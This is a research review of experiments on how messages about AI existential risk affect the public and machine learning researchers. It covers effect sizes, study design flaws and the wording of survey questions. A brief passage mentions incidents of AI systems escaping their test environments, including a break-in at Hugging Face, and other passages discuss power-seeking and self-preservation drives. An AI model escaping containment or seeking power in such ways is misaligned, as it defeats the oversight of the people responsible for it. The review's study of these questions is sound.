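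However, the existential headlines raised belief in existential harm only modestly more than belief in immediate harm. On the five-point scales, the increases were 0.28 and 0.25 points for existential harm, and 0.18 and 0.12 for immediate harm. If any alarming text about AI would have had the smaller effects, then about half of the effect on belief in existential harm came from raising the topic and half from the content. This division is rough, because a reader who comes to believe that AI could wipe out humanity might sensibly conclude that it can also do lesser damage.

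The answer scale also matters. Relative to the length of the scale, the effect on belief in existential harm was about half as large on the ten-point scale as on the five-point one, and it was not statistically significant after the adjustment. The five-point question was also somewhat unclear, because it asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem. After the first study, Hoes and Gilardi recognised that people might be confusing how likely a harm was with how bad it would be.

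Because the control group saw no headlines, comparisons with it cannot show how much of the quarter-point rise a placebo would have produced. The group that read about AI's benefits is close to a placebo group, since its members also spent a minute or so thinking about AI and read headlines in the same journalistic style, but without a warning. If they ended up as worried about catastrophe as those who read about extinction, the content of the headlines would hardly have mattered. Hoes and Gilardi have made their data public, so anyone can check this.

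### When every message seems to work

This view is appealing partly because in some studies every message seems to work. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes one such study by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public aware of threats to humanity. In December 2022, the group ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants in each survey read a news article or watched a video, such as a CNN report featuring Stephen Hawking or a clip by the YouTuber PewDiePie. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

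In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, again with 50 people per item. The average estimate rose after every item. The largest rise, 11 points, followed a *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known advocate of shutting down advanced AI development. The estimate rose by 8 or 9 points after items from CNN, CNBC, *The Economist* and Fox News, and by about 4 after another *Time* article and another Fox item.

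Neither study had a control group, and the Observatory does not describe assigning participants to items at random, so some of the rise might have happened without the items. The Observatory also scored its "awareness" figures generously, counting any rise in a participant's estimate as an effect and any fall as no effect. By that rule, the AI Impacts poll would have raised awareness in 20% of its participants, and the 15% who became less worried would count as unaffected.

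The Existential Risk Observatory suggested that trusted sources work better, since people trusted Fox less than the other outlets and its items did worst on some measures. The Fox video had the smallest effect on concern (0.7 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.5 for *The Economist*), but the two items raised the estimated chance of extinction by about the same amount. Longer articles also tended to do better, as longer arguments may have in the AI Impacts poll. With 50 people per item and no random assignment, all of these patterns are weak evidence.

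In a pilot for *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson randomly assigned 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family, to read one of four texts. The texts presented expert concern, AI that takes its goals too literally, an analogy for superintelligence, and a story about gradual loss of control. Afterwards, 79% said the reading had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, and the differences between the texts were not statistically significant (p = 0.179).

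The 79% may overstate how many participants became more concerned. They were asked whether the reading had changed their concern, instead of rating it before and after. The options were three degrees of "more concerned", one for no change and one for "less concerned". In the AI Impacts poll, where people gave a probability twice, only 20% raised it. The two groups read different texts, but many people who say a text made them more worried might well give the same probability as before.

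The pilot found no significant differences between the four texts, but it was too small to show that they were equally good. The loss-of-control story scored 1.88 on a scale from −1 to 3, and the text about literal goals scored 1.24. If the true differences were as large as those in the sample, a study of this size would find no significant difference more than half the time.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports a much larger study, which Johanna ran for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that powerful AI could cause catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. The first focused on the danger, the second on promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

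All three articles raised support for a federal AI regulator compared with the control group, and they did not differ significantly from one another, as the view predicts. But they differed clearly in how much they raised perceived existential risk. The fearful article raised it most and the hopeful one least, and 9% of people who read the fearful article gave the risk the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. An advocate of a new regulator might therefore conclude that the choice of article hardly matters, while someone trying to raise perceived risk would conclude that it does.

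### When the public has already heard

All these experiments rest on the assumption that the control group has not received the treatment, which is less likely to hold each year. Someone in the control group may have seen television reports about rogue AI the week before, and another page on the subject would add little. Social scientists call this pretreatment. It makes messages look weaker than they are, because the experiment compares people who have just read a warning with people who saw one earlier.

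Suppose a page raises concern by 0.4 points among people who have never heard of the idea of AI catastrophe and has no effect on anyone else. The experiment will measure an average effect of 0.4 points multiplied by the share of participants who had not heard of the idea. If 7% already know it, the measured effect is 0.37 points. The effect falls to 0.26 if 34% know it and to 0.08 if 80% do. Most studies would report in the last case that the page does not work, even though the page is the same in all three.

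The first two percentages come from the Existential Risk Observatory, which has asked Americans to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. The share who mentioned AI, robots or something similar was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the summer of 2026. The last two surveys had about 300 people each, so the ten-point rise between them is unlikely to be due to chance. Attention to AI risk surged again in the autumn of 2026, so the share is probably higher now.

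Otto, in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, calls the method rough and says that some participants plainly contradict themselves. The figures also understate pretreatment, because the survey counts people as aware only if they name AI, unprompted, among the three most likely causes of extinction. Someone who has read a dozen articles about AI catastrophe and dismissed them all would count as unaware, although another article is unlikely to tell them anything new.

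Raising the topic might work because it is news to people or because it reminds them of a danger they already know about. If it works as news, pretreatment should shrink the effect as more people hear about the danger. The effect of a reminder could last, because people who know about a danger can still go for weeks without thinking about it. The published figures seem at first to favour the news explanation. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe rose by 6.8 points in the Observatory's 2022 study, by 4 to 11 points in its 2023 study, and by only 1.3 points in the 2024 AI Impacts poll.

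But the AI Impacts participants read a short argument, not a full article or video, and they answered a different question. Awareness also nearly doubled between the Observatory's two studies, yet the effect did not obviously fall. And in 2026, after years of coverage, the Doomsday packet still changed people's opinion of AI considerably. A cleaner test would show the 2022 items to new participants now, this time with a control group and a placebo.

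Pretreatment can also distort the comparison between arguments, because the public has heard some of them far more often than others. For decades, films have shown machines turning on their makers. Fewer people have considered that AI might give one group of humans enough power to impose its values on everybody else, and that argument was among the most effective in the AI Impacts poll. It may have done well because it is a better argument, because it was the only one that was new to many participants, or both.

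## The view that researchers need different texts: reading experiments with machine learning researchers

People who think machine learning researchers need different texts advise giving them technical arguments backed by experiments, preferably from people in their field, rather than philosophical or alarming ones.

Marius Hobbhahn (2022), in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, gave similar advice after several years of conversations as a student in Tübingen. He found that academics were less likely to take him seriously if he began with human extinction, and showed more interest if he began with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to find out what goes on inside a neural network. He also advised sending papers, because doctoral students and postdocs tended not to take blog posts seriously.

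Much of the writing on AI risk began as blog posts, which is awkward for people who want to warn researchers. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, those worried about existential risk built their own institutions outside universities, including the online forum LessWrong, and until recently most academics dismissed them as a fringe. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared this suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion.

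The view that researchers need different texts combines several claims, since a text's technical content, tone, author and place of publication could each matter. These features usually vary together because machine learning researchers tend to write the technical papers and philosophers the philosophical essays. An experiment that compares whole texts can therefore show that researchers prefer one of them without showing which feature explains the preference.

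### Eight texts, one group of readers

Gates and Burns ran a small pilot in 2022, the first attempt to test what researchers think of these texts. They drew authors at random from the 2021 programmes of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main machine learning conferences. Participants read or watched eight pieces and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it. Most pieces received 28 sets of ratings, and a few 29 or 30.

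| Overall place | Piece | Author | Place in reading order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *More Is Different for AI* (introduction and three posts) | Jacob Steinhardt, machine learning professor | 3 |
| 2 | *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (talk) | Vael Gates, postdoc who interviewed AI researchers | 7 |
| 3 | *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | Sam Bowman, language technology researcher | 2 |
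| 4 | *Frequent arguments about alignment* | John Schulman, co-founder of OpenAI | 8 |
| 5 | *Of Myths and Moonshine* | Stuart Russell, computer scientist and textbook author | 1 |
| 6 | *Current work in AI Alignment* (talk) | Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 6 |
| 7 | *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | Ajeya Cotra, analyst at a grant-making foundation | 5 |
| 8 | *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (talk) | Joe Carlsmith, philosopher | 4 |

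Steinhardt came first on all three questions and Carlsmith last or joint last. Cotra's essay was an exception. It tied with Carlsmith's talk for last place on agreement but was level with the pieces by Schulman, Russell and Christiano on informativeness, so researchers seem to have learned something from it without agreeing with it.

In their written comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and wanted to hear from AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches, appeals to fear and a focus on existential risk, and they wanted authors to be realistic instead of speculative. These complaints fit the view closely, but the ranking fits it less well. Gates, who is not a machine learning researcher, came second. Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback, came sixth, and Russell, who co-wrote the field's best-known textbook, finished in the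 middle.

The gaps between neighbours were also small. Steinhardt's average for liking was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. One reader of the results calculated that if researchers liked the two equally, a gap of this size would still turn up about 29% of the time. That calculation treats the ratings as if they came from two separate groups, whereas the same people rated both pieces. If a person's two ratings correlate at 0.5 (an assumed figure), the standard error of the difference is

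√(0.2² + 0.2² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.2

instead of 0.28, and the 29% falls to roughly 15%. That is still too high to settle who came first. Both averages are well above 4, the neutral point, so these researchers did not dislike writing on AI safety as such.

The invitations were random, but everyone read all eight pieces in the same order. Gates and Burns also did not measure whether any piece made anyone more worried.

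The fixed order may also have affected the ranking. The three least popular pieces came one after another in the middle and took about 90 minutes in total. Tiredness alone probably doesn't explain this, because the Gates and Schulman pieces came later and were more popular. But Carlsmith's talk may have been less popular because it followed Steinhardt's posts, and Cotra's essay because it covered similar ground to the talk just before it. Giving each participant a different random order would have spread such effects evenly across the pieces with almost no extra work.

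### Paying people to read

The suggested reading times add up to three and a half hours. Few researchers would give a stranger that much time without pay. Gates and Burns paid their participants, but they do not state the amount in their write-up.

Most people who choose to read about AI risk already take it seriously, and paying people to read can bring in some who don't. Gates (2022), in *Announcing the AI Safety Field Building Hub*, described a related project that would send AI researchers arguments and ask for their criticism. Asking for a review gives sceptics a reason to read closely, although it may also encourage them to look for faults.

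Paying participants does not remove selection bias. For an earlier round of interviews, Gates emailed conference authors offering to pay them for their time, without mentioning AI safety, so the topic could not affect who accepted. Usually fewer than 5% replied, and Gates thought they were disproportionately friendly people with time to spare, or people who wanted the money. A fee that attracts a doctoral student may mean little to a senior researcher at a technology company, so such samples probably underrepresent the most influential people.

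Some participants may also have been polite about the runner-up, a talk by Gates, because the pieces carried their authors' names and Gates had been emailing the participants and owed them money. But participants criticised the pieces freely in their comments, so politeness is unlikely to explain the whole result.

Paid readers also finish the text, whereas someone who receives an unrequested link may close it after the first paragraph, or as soon as they see that it leads to a blog. Hobbhahn's advice to send papers instead of blog posts partly addresses this problem. A paid experiment measures how people respond to a text they have read, so a text that does well in the experiment could still fail because people don't open it.

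### Does liking reward saying little?

The most serious objection to the pilot is that the winning text, a series of posts by Steinhardt, hardly argues for existential risk. Most of the posts explain that machine learning systems gain unexpected abilities as they grow, so future systems may surprise us. The dangers appear mainly in the last post. A researcher could agree with nearly all of the series without changing their work. Carlsmith, by contrast, argues directly that AI systems may seek power and cause a catastrophe.

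Researchers who doubt that conclusion will tend to give lower ratings to any text that reaches it, however well written. The ranking may therefore mainly reflect how far each text departs from what researchers already believed, and an article unrelated to AI risk could have ranked first.

Gates's talk is the best evidence against this objection. It deals with alignment and existential risk throughout, yet it ranked second. If researchers simply marked down every piece that took extinction seriously, it should have ranked near the bottom. However, the talk had an unusual advantage because it reported how about 100 AI researchers had responded to the arguments, and these colleagues' objections were probably close to the participants' own. Its ranking suggests that researchers will tolerate direct discussion of existential risk if it addresses their doubts seriously, though one talk is weak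 evidence.

Defenders of gentle texts also argue that a researcher who accepts that larger models behave unpredictably has accepted one premise of the stronger argument, and might be more receptive to the rest a few months later. This could be true, but nobody has followed readers for long enough to find out. One reader of Gates and Burns worried that gentle introductions would win over researchers to "safety" who then choose topics with little relevance to existential risk.

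Another reader objected that the whole pilot presupposed the arguments were correct and needed only better framing. After skimming the comments, the reader thought many participants already knew the basic arguments and did not accept them. If so, rewriting the texts will achieve little, and it would be more useful to find out which premises researchers reject and whether they are right to.

Cotra's low ranking also conflicts with Hobbhahn's experience. He reported that detailed accounts of how deep learning could go wrong, such as Cotra's, usually worked well with academics. But he was a doctoral student making the case in person, mostly to other doctoral students. People are more polite face to face, and he could answer questions. The same argument may also sound more credible when a colleague makes it.

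### Swapping the names

The pilot cannot separate the effect of a text from the effect of its author. Participants who called a piece speculative or philosophical may have been describing the writing or reacting to a writer who lacked standing in their field. One reader suspected the latter and proposed an experiment that would show researchers the same texts under different names, with Cotra's essay attributed to a celebrated machine learning researcher.

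In *Nobel and novice* (2022), the economists Huber, Inoua and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on academic reviewers, testing how an author's fame affected the verdict on a research paper. They submitted a manuscript by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a young researcher, to a finance journal. Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only Inoua's. Invited reviewers were also more likely to agree to read the paper when they saw Smith's name.

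The large gap of 42 percentage points between two names on the same paper makes the status explanation hard to dismiss. The number itself shouldn't be applied to AI risk, because the finance reviewers were deciding whether a paper deserved publication, not whether to fear a catastrophe. But if researchers in one field judge the same pages so differently under different names, a gap of a point or so between two texts in a pilot could come from the names alone.

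To separate the effect of the text from that of the author's name, a team could randomly assign each researcher one of the four combinations of two texts and two names. The ratings would help show whether a campaigner should look for a respected messenger or rewrite the text. Putting false names on essays would deceive the participants, and some would recognise the originals. The finance experiment avoided deceiving participants because both men were authors, so either could be named truthfully. A paper on AI risk written jointly by a famous and an unknown machine learning researcher would allow the same method.

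### Four texts, assigned at random

Field did assign texts at random, so this small experiment comes closest to a proper test of the view. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and received 111 responses. Field also invited about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and the fellows of a Cambridge AI safety programme. Participants needed either an accepted paper or at least a year in a machine learning role. The sample therefore mixes established researchers with engineers, students and people who work on AI safety full time.

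Participants first rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Field had drawn these from common objections in transcripts of Gates's interviews. One was "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", where AGI means an AI system better at scientific and technical research than the best humans. Software then gave each participant one of four short excerpts:

- Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, a summary of the alignment problem that had also appeared in the 2022 pilot
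- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a well-known warning that is largely about other technologies
- Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario of rapid AI progress in the near future
- a WIRED article on a method for blocking malicious uses of AI, which avoids AGI and existential risk and served as the baseline

They then rated the nine statements again. By that stage 87 people remained, or about 22 per text if the software divided them evenly.

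Agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated fell a little, and agreement that technical researchers should be concerned about them rose a little. Neither these changes nor the differences between the texts were statistically significant.

Field suggests that these experts hold firm worldviews that a passage cannot easily change. One group tends to see AI as a tool that people control, and the other sees future AI as an agent that people may not be able to control. Those in the first group also tend to think that people can always turn AI off, that it will have no goals of its own and that its dangers are overstated. A single argument could well fail to change beliefs that support one another, because giving up one would make the others harder to hold.

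The experiment is poor evidence of such resistance. The consent form promised an excerpt that would take less than five minutes to read, compared with three and a half hours of material in the pilot. Few scientists would expect to change their opinion of their own field in that time, whether or not they had a worldview to defend. With 22 readers per text, the experiment could also have missed even a fairly useful effect. In addition, 24 people left before the end. If an alarming text drove away the readers it irritated most, those who stayed would look more receptive than the original group.

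The baseline was also less neutral than a placebo should be. The WIRED article was about blocking malicious uses of AI, so it reminded readers that such uses exist, and researchers may find that danger more believable than a loss of control. Hobbhahn found academics much more concerned about people who misuse AI than about unintended behaviour. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports that existential threat was not the greatest worry among more than 4,000 AI researchers surveyed. If the WIRED article raised concern by reminding readers of a worry they already had, using it as the baseline would understate the warnings' effect.

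Participants also rated how plausible and convincing they found the text, and Russell's excerpt scored highest. Field concludes that writing backed by an expert was received better than alarming scenarios or journalism. That agrees with the view, but Russell and Aschenbrenner differ in both reputation and argument, so this experiment, like the pilot, can't separate the effect of the author's name from that of the argument. Russell's essay had finished fifth of eight in 2022, behind three pieces by younger machine learning researchers, so its success here may be partly due to weaker competition.

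The written objections resemble those from the pilot. One participant found "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Others objected to extrapolating from a trend, evidently with Aschenbrenner's excerpt in mind. One pointed out that extrapolating the historical shrinking of transistors in the same way would predict impossibly small ones. Another compared the reasoning to old predictions that computers would match human intelligence once a chip had as many transistors as the brain has neurons. A calmer tone would not answer the objections to extrapolation, because they concern the inference. An author would have to explain why this trend should continue, or make the argument without it.

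One participant had a different kind of complaint, fearing that the United States would follow Europe in restricting AI and fall behind its enemies. Field published only a selection of the comments, so they do not show how common each objection was.

### Do sceptics just not know the arguments?

Before the reading, 77% of Field's participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the participants must have thought that the risks deserve researchers' concern and also that they are generally overstated.

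Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. Participants rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning:

| Idea | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it fairly well or better |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) | 58% | 23% |
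| Instrumental convergence (different goals leading to the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation) | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (building AI to pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser) | 77% | 8% |

The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well.

People who knew these terms were less sceptical. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AI systems that misbehave, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. If ignorance causes scepticism, a good explanatory text should work well on researchers, because most of them have not heard the case.

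The correlation is weak, however, and could have other causes. Researchers who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so the worry may have come first. The sample also included seven or eight full-time safety researchers, judging from the published percentages and averages. They know all the vocabulary and are far more concerned than everyone else, and even so few people can create a correlation across the whole sample.

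Suppose that safety researchers were 9% of the sample and scored 2 points higher than the others on the five-step scale of familiarity, and that the standard deviation of familiarity was 1.3. These last two figures are assumptions. On the belief that risks are overstated, the safety researchers' average was about 1.75 points lower, and the standard deviation was 1.19. If familiarity made no difference at all within either group, the correlation in the combined sample would still be

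0.09 × 0.91 × 2 × (−1.75) / (1.3 × 1.19) ≈ −0.19

That is most of the −0.23 that Field found. Repeating the analysis without the safety researchers would show how much of the relationship remains among the people a campaigner would want to reach.

People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Most participants did not know the phrase "instrumental convergence", but about half agreed with a claim close to what it predicts, that advanced AI systems would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. Specialists also often lack vocabulary from neighbouring areas. For example, 41% of participants had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning textbooks.

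The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) has the same limitation. Students who had taken a class in AI were more likely than others to agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The class may have persuaded them, or students who already thought AI was very important may have chosen the class. Only an experiment that taught the ideas to randomly chosen people and then asked everyone about the risks could separate these explanations, and Field's readings were too short to teach much.

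### Since 2025

Nobody appears to have published another reading experiment on machine learning researchers, engineers or computer science students since Field's. The nearest later study is Kestin and Soares (2026), *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which surveyed people at Harvard before and after a talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. The study matched the before and after answers of 89 people. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate of the risk and 20% lowered it, whereas 60% of those with little prior familiarity raised theirs. The study had no control group, people chose to attend, and the self-described experts had not necessarily published in machine learning.

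Participants in 2022 complained that the texts were speculative and short of evidence. At the time, nearly all the evidence concerned imagined future systems. A text written now could describe incidents in which AI systems escaped their test environments, including the break-in at Hugging Face that Engagious put into its script for the public. If the complaint about evidence was sincere, a technical account of such an incident should persuade researchers more than Carlsmith's argument does. If researchers mainly dislike the conclusion or distrust the people who draw it, they will raise new objections to the account. A team could test this by randomly assigning conference authors to read the incident report, the philosophical argument or a technical paper unrelated to risk, then asking for their p(doom).

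## Do message effects shrink as technical knowledge grows?

There are only a couple of small reading experiments on machine learning researchers, but many results from the public. The public results are a better guide to reaching researchers if people who know more respond to arguments much as everyone else does. However, "knowing more" can mean being good at machine learning, having read the arguments about AI risk, or having a firm opinion about them.

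Technical skill is a poor guide to how much time a researcher has spent on arguments about AI risk. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Only about 10% had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey. People without technical skill may also know the arguments well, as a philosophy student might, and many people hold firm opinions without having the skill or having read the arguments.

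### Why knowledge might matter

Suppose Anna and Ben both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. Anna picked the number on the spot, while Ben reached it after years of reading. They then read the same article, which puts the chance at 40%. A sensible response is to average the two numbers, with more weight on whichever rests on more information. If Anna gives her own number twice the weight of the article's, and Ben gives his fourteen times the weight, they end up here:

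- Anna: (2 × 10% + 40%) / 3 = 20%
- Ben: (14 × 10% + 40%) / 15 = 12%

Anna moves by 10 points and Ben by 2, although a survey taken beforehand would have shown no difference between them.

This explanation works if the article offers a rival estimate, but if it offers reasons instead, Ben's resistance needs another explanation. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. If the facts in the article are three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, changes the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. The result doesn't depend on how firmly someone held the original 10%, so Anna and Ben should both arrive at 25% if the article is equally new to both. But Ben probably allowed for most of its points when he settled on 10%, and he would be wrong to count them twice.

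On this account, familiarity with the arguments, more than technical knowledge, should shrink a message's effect. An excellent engineer who has never heard the arguments should change their views about as much as Anna, unless their technical knowledge gives them reason to think the evidence is weak.

Another theory is that knowledge helps people defend what they already believe. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, because people want to reach a particular conclusion as well as to be right. Someone who trains neural networks for a living can think of objections to an argument about loss of control that would not occur to most readers. If researchers use their knowledge this way, the same article might make worried researchers more worried and sceptical ones more sceptical. If worry rose by 5 points in half of the researchers and fell by 5 in the other half, the average effect would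 be zero, the same as if nobody had changed their view.

### How well the backlash claim has held up

The psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper concluded from a classic 1979 experiment on capital punishment that supporters and opponents could each find support for their views in the same evidence, and so become more polarized. Later work in political science reported similar backlash, in which an argument strengthens the belief it attacks.

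In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2021), Alexander Coppock argues that these findings came from weak research designs. When he and Andrew Guess reran the 1979 study with a new design, they found no backlash. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested more than fifty corrections of false claims and also found none. Coppock accepts that backlash has probably happened at some point, but he thinks it is rare.

The narrower claim that more able people are more biased is less well supported than its fame suggests. Dan Kahan and colleagues found that people who were better with numbers showed more political bias when reading a table of invented data on gun control. Attempts to reproduce this have had mixed results, and some large ones found no link between numerical skill and bias.

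Given these results, a good argument about AI risk is unlikely to make most sceptical researchers more sceptical. The results are weaker evidence on whether researchers would resist the argument, because hardly any participants were experts judging a claim about their own field.

### One op-ed, two audiences

Coppock thinks persuasion runs in parallel, meaning that the same information moves groups in the same direction and by about the same amount, even if they start far apart. He calls the strong form of this claim, that the effect is identical for everybody, trivially easy to refute. The weaker form is only that no group moves in the opposite direction. In his dissertation, Coppock (2016) looked for negative effects across 20 experiments and found none, whether he divided people by demographics or by their earlier opinions. A typical effect is about a tenth of a standard deviation, and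 between a third and a half of it remains after ten days.

One of these experiments is the closest thing to a test of the same message on the public and on professionals. Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby used a newspaper article of about 1,000 words in which Senator Rand Paul proposed a flat tax of 14.5%. They randomly assigned people to read it or to read nothing, then asked how strongly they favoured a flat tax on a seven-point scale. They ran the experiment on 860 online workers and again on 518 policy professionals, such as congressional staff, journalists and lawyers in Washington. The table gives the effects in points, with standard errors in brackets:

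| | Online workers | Policy professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 1.13 (0.20) | 0.52 (0.25) |
| Democrats | 0.54 (0.15) | 0.29 (0.20) |

All four effects are positive, which Coppock counts as clear evidence of persuasion in parallel. But in both parties, the professionals moved only about half as far as the online workers. A new calculation from these figures, combining the parties, puts the gap at 0.39 points (standard error 0.20). Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 5% of the time, so the difference is probably real, though far from certain.

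The gap between professionals and online workers also grew. After ten days, less than half of the effect on professionals remained, compared with 80% of the effect on Republican online workers and 58% of the effect on Democratic ones.

The experiment does not show why the professionals moved less. Many had presumably heard the case for a flat tax before, so they had less to learn from the article. They also held stronger partisan opinions. Among those who read nothing, the parties were about 2.5 points apart, compared with just over one point among the online workers. AI researchers may differ from these professionals in both respects. Most of Field's participants, for example, did not know the standard vocabulary of AI safety, so an article on AI risk could be less familiar to them than a flat-tax article was to Washington staff.

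Coppock also excludes group cues, which could matter a great deal with researchers. These messages tell people which side supports something, and they can move people in opposite directions. When Americans learn that Republicans in Congress back a bill, Republicans tend to like it more and Democrats less. If a researcher sees AI safety as a rival camp, an article's argument might persuade them a little while a familiar safety advocate's name on it acts as a group cue and puts them off.

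In his experiments, people also moved towards information they disliked about as much as towards information they liked, which suggests that someone can dislike a message without resisting it. Researchers in the 2022 pilot liked Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI least, but it could have shifted their views as much as the texts they preferred.

### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares did measure how far people moved, at the talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered Kestin's questions and counterarguments for about 35 and the audience's for another 13. Attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similar, both before and after the event. Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range to work out average changes for the 89 people whose answers they could match:

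| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Average change | Share who went up | Share who went down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 points | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | −4 points | 0% | 20% |

(The remaining person had heard nothing at all beforehand.)

The steady decline is consistent with familiarity shrinking a message's effect. Familiarity had no significant relationship with people's first estimates, so newcomers did not simply start lower and have more room to rise.

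The fall among the experts is much less certain because it comes from only two of the ten. If each moved down by one 20-point range, the average change across all ten would be −4. If two people change their minds and each is equally likely to go up or down, both will go down a quarter of the time, which is the p-value of 0.25 that Kestin and Soares report. They suggest that experts may have been more receptive to one of Kestin's counterarguments, that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. That could be right, but changes in two people are too little evidence to support an explanation.

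Stronger evidence is that none of the ten experts went up, compared with 29 of the 89 people in the whole audience. If expertise made no difference, the chance of this would be only about 1.5%, as calculated for this report. So the experts seem to have been harder to persuade than the audience as a whole. They were not clearly different from the people who had heard "a great deal", since there is about an 8% chance that ten people drawn from that group would include nobody who went up.

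"Expert" here refers only to how much someone had heard or read about AI risk, so the event provides evidence about familiarity but almost none about technical skill.

Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, which could have produced some of the pattern. People whose estimates had just jumped by 20 points might have concluded that they had known very little, while people who heard nothing new might have felt like experts. Asking before the event would have avoided this.

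Attendees were already worried before the talk. Their median estimate was in the 40–60% range, and 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Selection may also have differed between groups. People who knew little about AI risk but still came were probably unusually open to the idea, while some of the experts may have come to argue.

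The event had no control group. Attendees had just spent an hour in a hall with the book's author and knew what answer he hoped for. Their answers were anonymous, which would reduce the pressure to please him. But people without a settled opinion may be more easily swayed by that pressure, which would also produce the largest increase among newcomers.

Kestin and Soares asked people how confident they were in their first estimate, so their data could test the role of firm opinions more directly. If people with firm opinions are harder to persuade, confident people should have changed their estimates less than unsure people with the same familiarity. Kestin and Soares report that confidence rose most among those with little familiarity, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, but they don't report whether initial confidence predicted who changed their estimate.

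### When only the question changes

The largest randomized experiments on AI researchers tested the wording of questions rather than arguments. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues gave random subsets of researchers different versions of some questions to see how much the wording affected the answers.

Some versions asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the researchers gave the number of years until this had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being possible. The other half gave its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they average the two.

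Asking about occupations instead of tasks made a still larger difference. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but didn't give a 50% chance that they could take over every occupation until 2116. This gap is odd because occupations consist of tasks. But the questions also differed in other ways. Researchers asked about all occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons and other workers one by one, and only those asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

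The gaps were smaller for extinction. Each researcher received one of three questions about the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment:

| What would cause it | Researchers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
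| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so answers to the second question should have been no higher than answers to the first. Their mean was 3.2 points higher. A new calculation from the published figures gives this gap a standard error of about 1.2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Answers to the second question were also higher in a smaller survey in 2022. Naming a specific cause probably makes a catastrophe easier to picture, and people often judge a detailed event to be more likely than a general one that includes it.

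The 3.2-point effect of a few words in a question is about 0.13 standard deviations, roughly what Coppock considers typical for an entire newspaper article.

Every researcher also divided 100% among five possible long-run outcomes of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). On average, they gave the worst outcome 9%. Press coverage still tended to report a single number. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes January 2024 headlines that all gave a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

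Grace and colleagues gave half of the researchers a definition of AI safety research with an extra example about reducing bias in AI models. The example made practically no difference to how much priority the researchers thought society should give to such research.

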